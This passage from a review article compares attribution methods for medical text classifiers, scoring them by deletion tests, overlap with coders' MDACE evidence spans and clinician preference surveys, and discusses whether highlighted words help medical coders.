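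Leave-one-out has the lowest comprehensiveness of the four methods, but it was the best at highlighting words from the one or two sentences in each note that contained the urgent finding. Delaunay found that 55% of its top words came from those sentences, compared with 50% for LIME, 48% for each version of KernelSHAP and 33% for a random ranking. All four methods also mostly avoided alarming but irrelevant sentences, such as one about a worried family.

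This second test measures plausibility. Delaunay counted only correctly classified notes, but a classifier that gets 64% of triage notes right may sometimes reach the right label for the wrong reason. The comprehensiveness scores are better evidence of which words the classifier used.

### Comparisons on real medical text

ProtoPatient's highlights did better in a deletion test than LIME, leave-one-out with replaced words, and two gradient methods. Van Aken and colleagues masked more and more of the highlighted tokens and measured how quickly the predictions got worse for sepsis, pneumonia and bleeding in the brain. ProtoPatient's predictions got worse fastest for all three, which the researchers say proves its explanations are more faithful.

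The researchers applied LIME and the other methods to PubMedBERT, a different classifier from ProtoPatient, which makes the comparison unfair. Edin and colleagues showed with toy models that perfect attributions for two models can get very different deletion scores, so a difference in scores here may only mean that ProtoPatient depends on fewer words. Measuring the fall in confidence wouldn't make the comparison fair either, because ProtoPatient's formula can't produce a probability above 0.5. The researchers could have avoided the problem by running the other methods on ProtoPatient.

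*Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (2026) compares methods on a single classifier, which judges whether a published medical study is methodologically rigorous. The researchers sampled 200 studies evenly across the range of predicted probabilities, so that difficult cases were overrepresented. The classifier got 70.5% of the sample right, compared with 87.9% of its full validation set.

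The metric was a version of AOPC that masks tokens with positive scores and tokens with negative scores separately. Like any AOPC, it tests only how the attributions rank the tokens. Partition SHAP scored 0.222 (95% interval 0.200 to 0.244) and integrated gradients scored 0.225 (0.202 to 0.247). The intervals overlap almost entirely, so these results give no reason to prefer either method.

Yet the two methods' token scores had a correlation of only 0.367, so a linear relationship accounts for about 13% of the variation. A reader could therefore get quite different explanations from two methods that look equally faithful. One possible reason for the low correlation is that the researchers' SHAP explainer used only 86 masked versions of a 512-token text. With so few, it probably assigned much of the credit to whole groups of tokens rather than to individual ones.

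The baseline for integrated gradients may have added to the disagreement. It contained only padding tokens, and the classifier gave it an 11.7% probability of being rigorous, although 41.5% of the sampled studies were rigorous. If the classifier gave a study a probability of 12%, its scores had to add up to almost zero, which makes it hard to explain why the classifier rated the study so low. The researchers acknowledge that the baseline may exaggerate the importance of tokens that support the "rigorous" label.

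These results are also only indirect evidence about patient notes. The texts describe research in edited prose and contain clear signal words such as "randomized", "blind" and "pilot". They have little of the shorthand and copied text that make clinical notes difficult.

### A language model as the explainer

The same researchers tested whether GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, could produce the scores. It first obtained the classifier's output with each token masked in turn. Over ten more rounds, it chose another 100 to 300 combinations of tokens to mask, using the earlier results. It then wrote a score for every token, 20 at a time. One version of the prompt included the tokens themselves, and the other gave only the number of tokens.

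The AOPC was 0.029 with the tokens and 0.025 without them. The tokens' scores had almost no correlation with those of SHAP or integrated gradients. On average, the tokens that GPT-4o marked as evidence against the "rigorous" label supported it. Reversing all the signs made the overall results worse, so GPT-4o hadn't simply swapped the positive and negative signs.

This failure is surprising because the first round had already returned everything needed for leave-one-out, and a few lines of code could have subtracted each output from the original one. The researchers don't report leave-one-out scores, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o handled the numbers badly or whether leave-one-out would also have done poorly on this classifier. They found that GPT-4o almost always defined importance sensibly, as the change in probability after masking.

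The procedure cost about one dollar per text and was slower than the other methods. The researchers used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and only two prompts, so their result doesn't show what newer models could do. A model that can write and run code could do the subtraction, but it would be running leave-one-out, and the hospital would have the added expense of the language model.

### Reducing the note to keywords

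Miok and colleagues recommend scoring phrases or medical terms instead of single tokens, but they don't test this. Another proposal is keyword distillation, which reduces a note to a short list of medical keywords and gives the classifier only that list. A framework called TT-XAI applies this method to discharge notes.

Replacing a long note with a short list of keywords should make LIME's scores easier to distinguish from noise. Suppose a list of 30 keywords replaces a note with 400 distinct words, and LIME uses 1,000 copies. By the earlier error estimate, the standard error of each score falls only from 0.020 to 0.016. But if a confidence of 0.94 is split equally among the words, the average score rises from 0.002 to 0.031, about twice the standard error. Deleting items from a list also doesn't break any grammar.

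Better deletion scores would still be weak evidence that the attributions are more faithful, because the keyword classifier is a different model and each deletion removes a larger share of its input text. Higher ratings from doctors, or from another language model, would show only that the attributions are plausible.

The biggest risk is in choosing the keywords, because word scores for the classifier don't cover that step. If keyword selection turns "no fever, no neck stiffness" into "fever, neck stiffness", even a perfect attribution can only show that the classifier relied on a fever the patient didn't have. A hospital should therefore add and remove negations in the original notes and check that the final prediction changes correctly.

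## Comparing highlighted words with clinicians' evidence

Another way to judge an attribution is to compare its highlighted words with the words that experts mark as the reason for a label. Medical coders assign standard codes to a patient's diagnoses and procedures for billing and statistics. Their work suits this comparison because they have to justify their decisions from the record. The codes usually come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), whose current American version has about 69,000 diagnosis codes.

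According to *Automated clinical coding* (2022), a coder in Scotland's health service handles about 60 cases a day, or one every seven to eight minutes. Coding accuracy in UK studies averaged around 83%, with a range of 50% to 98%. A classifier can suggest codes, but a coder still has to find the passage that justifies each one, and highlighted words are meant to shorten that search.

### How coders marked the evidence

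*MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) published a set of intensive-care records in which professional coders marked the passage, or evidence span, that justifies each code. *Code Like Humans* (2025) still counted MDACE among the very few public datasets with such evidence for long clinical notes.

Two coders marked enough evidence in 302 inpatient records to justify each code. Coders normally work this way, ignoring equally good evidence they find later. Two others coded 52 records for doctors' fees and tried to mark all the evidence. The inpatient team marked 3,934 spans and the fee team 5,563, averaging about two tokens per span.

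Before the main work began, the coders in each team independently annotated the same three records. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance), was 0.53 for inpatient coding and 0.24 for fee coding. After they discussed their differences and a supervisor settled those that remained, it rose to 0.97 and 0.96. The earlier figures are a better guide to how closely two people would agree on new records, and therefore to how much agreement we can expect from a classifier.

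Coders disagreed early on partly because they marked the same evidence in different places. The spans also contain mistakes. For example, one coder marked only "effusions" where Cheng and colleagues considered "bilateral pleural effusions" correct.

### Scoring the overlap

Suppose an invented note mentions "peptic ulcer disease" in the medical history and again in the discharge diagnoses, and the coder marked only the first mention. An attribution highlights "ulcer" and "disease" in that mention, along with "omeprazole" and "nausea" elsewhere. Two of its four highlighted words are in the marked span, so its precision is 2/4, or 0.50. It found two of the span's three words, so its recall is 2/3, or 0.67. The usual summary is F1:

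F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57

A stricter score counts only exact spans, and this attribution would get zero. Cheng and colleagues also use a version that ignores position and compares only the words themselves. The difference is large if an attribution highlights all of "peptic ulcer disease" in the discharge diagnoses:

| Highlighted words | F1 at the marked position | F1 ignoring position |
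|---|---|---|
| "ulcer disease" in the first mention, "omeprazole", "nausea" | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| "peptic ulcer disease" in the second mention | 0 | 1 |

On inpatient discharge summaries, the best method that Cheng and colleagues tested had an F1 of 43.0% when highlighted words had to be in the positions the coder marked, and 56.8% when they ignored position. Much of the apparent error therefore came from highlighting the right words in another place. But ignoring position can count a word as a match when its meaning is different, such as "hr" for "hour" where the coder had marked "hr" for "heart rate".

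Multi-word spans were much harder to match. In a sample of 50 spans, the method exactly matched 30 of the 33 single-word spans but only 3 of the 17 longer ones. For the longer spans, it often returned only a fragment, such as "peptic".

### Why a match isn't evidence of faithfulness

An attribution that highlights exactly the words a coder marked is plausible, but the classifier may still have used the second mention of the disease, or the drug. Deleting words from the note can distinguish these cases. Here are invented probabilities for the ulcer code from three classifiers:

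| Text deleted | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| First mention of the disease | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Both mentions | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Both mentions and "omeprazole" | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

A highlight on the first mention would get a perfect overlap score for all three classifiers. Classifier A needs that mention, B can use either, and C assigns the code from the drug alone. Classifier C would also give the code to a patient who takes omeprazole for heartburn, and the highlight would not show this fault.

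The overlap scores also cover codes that the classifier didn't assign. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, examined a classifier that rejected the correct code in 212 of 586 test cases, giving it a probability below 0.5. Highlighting the coder's evidence in those cases still raised the score, although in practice a coder would never see those highlights.

### Matching coders without training on their evidence

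Marking evidence is expensive, and each new code system needs its own annotations. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, tried to produce equally good explanations without them. The approach they wanted to match, from Cheng and colleagues, trains the attention weights to agree with the coders' spans. Edin and colleagues instead tried three kinds of training that might make a classifier ignore irrelevant words:

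- **Input gradient regularization** penalises the classifier if small changes to the word embeddings would greatly change its training loss.
- **Projected gradient descent** finds the small disturbance of the embeddings that harms the prediction most, and trains the classifier to give the right codes anyway.
- **Token masking** looks for a small set of tokens that preserves the classifier's output, masks the other 90% or so, and trains a copy of the classifier to give the same output from what remains.

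They also proposed a new attribution method, AttInGrad. It multiplies each token's attention weight by the size of its gradient times input:

score(i) = a_i × ‖e_i ⊙ ∂f/∂e_i‖

Here a_i is the attention weight for the code, e_i is the token's embedding, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the bars give the length of the resulting vector. A token gets a high score only if it is important under both methods.

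They trained each version of the classifier ten times and tested it on 61 discharge summaries. These are the average F1 scores, in percent, for overlap with the coders' spans:

| Attribution method | Ordinary training | Token masking | Attention trained on spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 | 37.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradient times input | 31.6 | 33.1 | 32.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 | 33.4 | 32.2 |
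| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 41.9 | 43.0 |

With token masking, AttInGrad almost equalled the attention weights trained on the spans. It also left far fewer codes without any highlighted words than attention did. On the ordinary classifier, no token reached the highlighting threshold in 3.0% of cases with AttInGrad and 21.1% with attention.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the attribution method. Token masking added only 0.4 points to AttInGrad's F1, with a standard error of about 1.5, and the other two kinds of training lowered it slightly. A hospital could therefore get most of the benefit without retraining its classifier. It would still need some annotated evidence because, as Beckh and colleagues point out, Edin and colleagues used annotated spans to choose the threshold.

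The table also suggests that training on spans changed the attention weights more than it changed what the classifier relied on. It raised the F1 of attention by 5.6 points but that of the two gradient methods by less than half a point. Edin and colleagues tentatively draw the same conclusion. If they are right, the training made the highlights look more like a coder's reasons without much changing how the classifier reached its predictions.

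Edin and colleagues also measured faithfulness with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two scores based on deleting words. Token masking with AttInGrad did better on both than the method trained on spans, but the two methods used different classifiers, and Edin and colleagues warn that deletion scores are unsuitable for comparing classifiers. AttInGrad was also more faithful than attention on the same classifier, which is a more informative comparison. Compared with the gradient methods, it had better comprehensiveness but slightly worse sufficiency.

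#### Highlights on tokens with no meaning

Attention often gave high weights to punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits. Such tokens made up 32.2% of the text but only 5.8% of the coders' spans. Setting these tokens' scores to zero raised attention's F1 from 36.5% to 40.2%. Training runs that highlighted more of them also had lower comprehensiveness, so the problem affected more than how the highlights looked.

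Edin and colleagues suspect that the classifier stores information about the surrounding words in these tokens and reads it in the final layer. Nothing in the training determines which tokens it uses, so the highlights vary between runs. Attention's F1 score on the ordinary classifier had a standard deviation of 5.3 points over the ten runs, so a hospital that trains only one classifier could get a much better or worse result than the average.

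Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, looked for this stored information. In one note, attention highlighted "and" as a reason for assigning the code for a wound infection after surgery. They broke the token's internal vector down into a few learned features, one of which was associated with wounds failing to heal. The features linked over 90% of such highlighted stopwords to the right code, but the test was fairly lenient because the code only had to be among the ten most strongly associated with a feature.

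The highlight on "and" may therefore correctly show where the final layer found its information, but it does not help a coder, who needs to know which written words that information came from.

### What the coders' evidence looks like

Beckh and colleagues studied the MDACE spans themselves and found that the wording varied much more for some codes than for others. The code for high blood pressure had 133 spans but only eight wordings, such as "hypertension" and "HTN", while the code for a history of smoking had 19 wordings in 20 spans. For most codes, the spans shared almost no words with the official description, though a few, such as "snoring", matched closely. A simple search for the description could find evidence for those few codes without a neural network.

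Some of the spans that coders marked don't justify the code on their own. For a patient who had smoked years earlier, the coder marked "in the distant past" but not the word "smoked". An attribution that highlights "smoked" would count as wrong, although that word is more informative than the coder's span.

The two teams also marked different evidence. Beckh and colleagues expected the inpatient team's spans to be a subset of the fee team's more complete ones. Both teams assigned the same code in 331 cases, but the inpatient evidence was a strict subset in only 55 of these. The 55 exclude cases where the evidence was identical, so the count somewhat exaggerates the disagreement.

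#### Five kinds of match

F1 doesn't show whether a highlight would lead a coder to the right part of the note. Beckh and colleagues therefore sort the highlights for each code into five categories:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exact | The highlighted words are the same as the marked ones |
| Proximate | Every marked passage has at least one highlighted word, and any other highlights are within ten tokens |
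| Partial | Some words match, but a marked passage has no highlight or some highlights are further away |
| No match | None of the highlighted words are in a marked passage |
| Empty | No word reached the threshold |

Beckh and colleagues applied AttInGrad to two of the classifiers from Edin and colleagues, one trained on the evidence spans and the other trained with input gradient regularization. For the classifier trained on the spans, AttInGrad highlighted at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases, though exact matches were much less common. This classifier had more exact matches and fewer empty results than the other, and the results for the two fell into the same category in 74% of cases. Beckh and colleagues chose the training runs with the best explanation scores, so a typical run would probably do worse.

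Highlighted words that didn't match the clinicians' evidence could still be useful. Two of the researchers compared these words with the marked evidence and found that about half had the same meaning. This is a rough estimate because the two have only basic medical knowledge and didn't look at the context.

The classifiers handled abbreviations such as "GERD" for acid reflux well. They missed "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" in capitals, which the tokenizer had split into nine fragments. They also tended to highlight every mention of a disease, in one case "hypertension" in four places. A coder who wants one reason may find this annoying, but highlighting all four mentions could be more faithful than highlighting one if the classifier uses them all.

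The classifiers also highlighted treatments and related illnesses, such as the drug acyclovir along with "shingles", and "anxiety" along with "depression". Beckh and colleagues ask whether a drug should count as evidence, since doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one condition. Such a highlight is useful to someone checking the classifier because it may reveal the same fault as in classifier C.

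#### Models that write out their evidence

Newer systems can generate the evidence as text. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *From Documents to Spans*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to write a passage from the record, then the code it supports. Nearly 99% of its passages appeared word for word in the record. Of the passages, 74.5% overlapped at least partly with a marked span, and for 54.2% the shared tokens made up more than half of all the tokens in either the passage or the span.

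Zhang and colleagues describe MDACE as a benchmark for the faithfulness of evidence, but these figures measure plausibility. The model can still read the whole record when it writes the code, so the passage it has just written may not have determined the code. One test would be to change "peptic ulcer disease" to another illness in that passage, let the model continue from there, and see whether the code changes.

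### What clinicians prefer

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 clinicians in the United States to compare four kinds of explanation. About 78% were nurses or nurse practitioners, and only three were doctors. The explanations concerned a classifier that reads intensive-care admission notes and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital. The participants saw:

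- words highlighted by LIME, with different colours for and against the prediction
- the 30% of words with the highest attention weights
- the three most similar earlier patients with the predicted outcome
- reasons for and against the prediction, written by GPT-4

Fifteen clinicians liked the written reasons best, twelve preferred LIME, and none ranked attention first. Participants found the written reasons easy to follow and close to their own thinking. Fourteen said the words LIME highlighted matched their thought process, and one praised the highlights on "intubated" and "unresponsive". Twenty-one complained that attention highlighted irrelevant words, such as "of" and "with". Similar patients were the least popular choice for clinical use, but they increased trust more than either kind of highlighting.

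The most popular explanation, written by GPT-4, also had the weakest connection to the classifier. GPT-4 received the note and the predicted outcome and listed reasons for and against that outcome. It had no access to the classifier's internal workings, so it could have written an equally convincing list for a classifier that relied on the length of the note.

Hou and Wang also checked the examples beforehand for obviously wrong or irrelevant content, and they asked for opinions rather than measuring decisions. Their survey therefore can't show whether the explanations would have helped clinicians notice the classifier's mistakes. This matters because the classifier was less accurate on the test notes than simply predicting that every patient would survive (about 88% compared with 90%).

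### Do highlights improve decisions?

We found no controlled study that tests whether highlighted words help clinicians make better decisions from text, or lead them to accept wrong predictions, though one may exist. The closest is *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), which tested suggested labels rather than highlighted words. In it, 18 people with clinical training labelled passages in hospital notes. They corrected some of the system's errors but took less initiative.

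Studies of coding software test the whole tool, so they cannot isolate the effect of highlighting. In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* (2021), eight coders worked first without a system that suggests codes and then with it. Their median F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.922, but they were no faster. Practice may explain part of the gain, since everyone used the system second. Two of the eight did slightly worse with it. Two later randomised trials, *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (2025) and *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* (2026), also test complete tools.

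#### The case for imperfect highlights

A coder who checks a suggested code needs to know whether the record supports it. If a highlight leads the coder to a sentence in which a doctor diagnoses peptic ulcer disease, the coder can confirm the code by reading it, even if the classifier relied on another mention of the disease. Beckh and colleagues assume this kind of use when they count nearby highlights as successes. The clinicians in the survey also valued speed, and one of them said, "Highlight saves time and we need that."

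This argument is convincing for medical coding, provided that the coder reads the whole sentence, because the highlighted words "peptic ulcer disease" could come from "no history of peptic ulcer disease".

#### The case against them

Plausible highlights may also make people trust predictions they should question. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier experiment with text in which highlighted words increased people's trust in a model's predictions even when the words were chosen at random. This evidence is second-hand and may not apply to clinicians.

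Edin and colleagues also warn that choosing attribution methods for their plausibility favours those that conceal a classifier's errors.

Unfaithful highlights can mislead much more easily when a model predicts an outcome such as death in hospital, because no sentence in an admission note can confirm that a patient will die. "Intubated" is a sensible reason to expect a bad outcome, but it doesn't show that this prediction is right, so a doctor can't check the prediction against the note the way a coder checks a diagnosis.

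A trial could measure both effects by randomly assigning clinicians to see predictions alone, predictions with an attribution method's highlights, or predictions with the same number of random highlights. It would have to include known errors and report separately how often people accept correct and wrong predictions. Suppose, for example, that highlights raise the acceptance of correct codes from 80% to 90% and of wrong codes from 30% to 50%. The benefit then depends on how often the classifier is right:

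| Share of suggested codes that are correct | Right decisions per 100, no highlights | Right decisions per 100, with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79 | 86 |
| 57% | 76 | 73 |

The second row uses the precision that Zhang and colleagues' model reached on MDACE when choosing from all ICD codes. With these invented acceptance rates, highlights improve the overall result only if more than two-thirds of the suggestions are correct. Even in the first row, coders accept five wrong codes per 100 suggestions with highlights, up from three without them.
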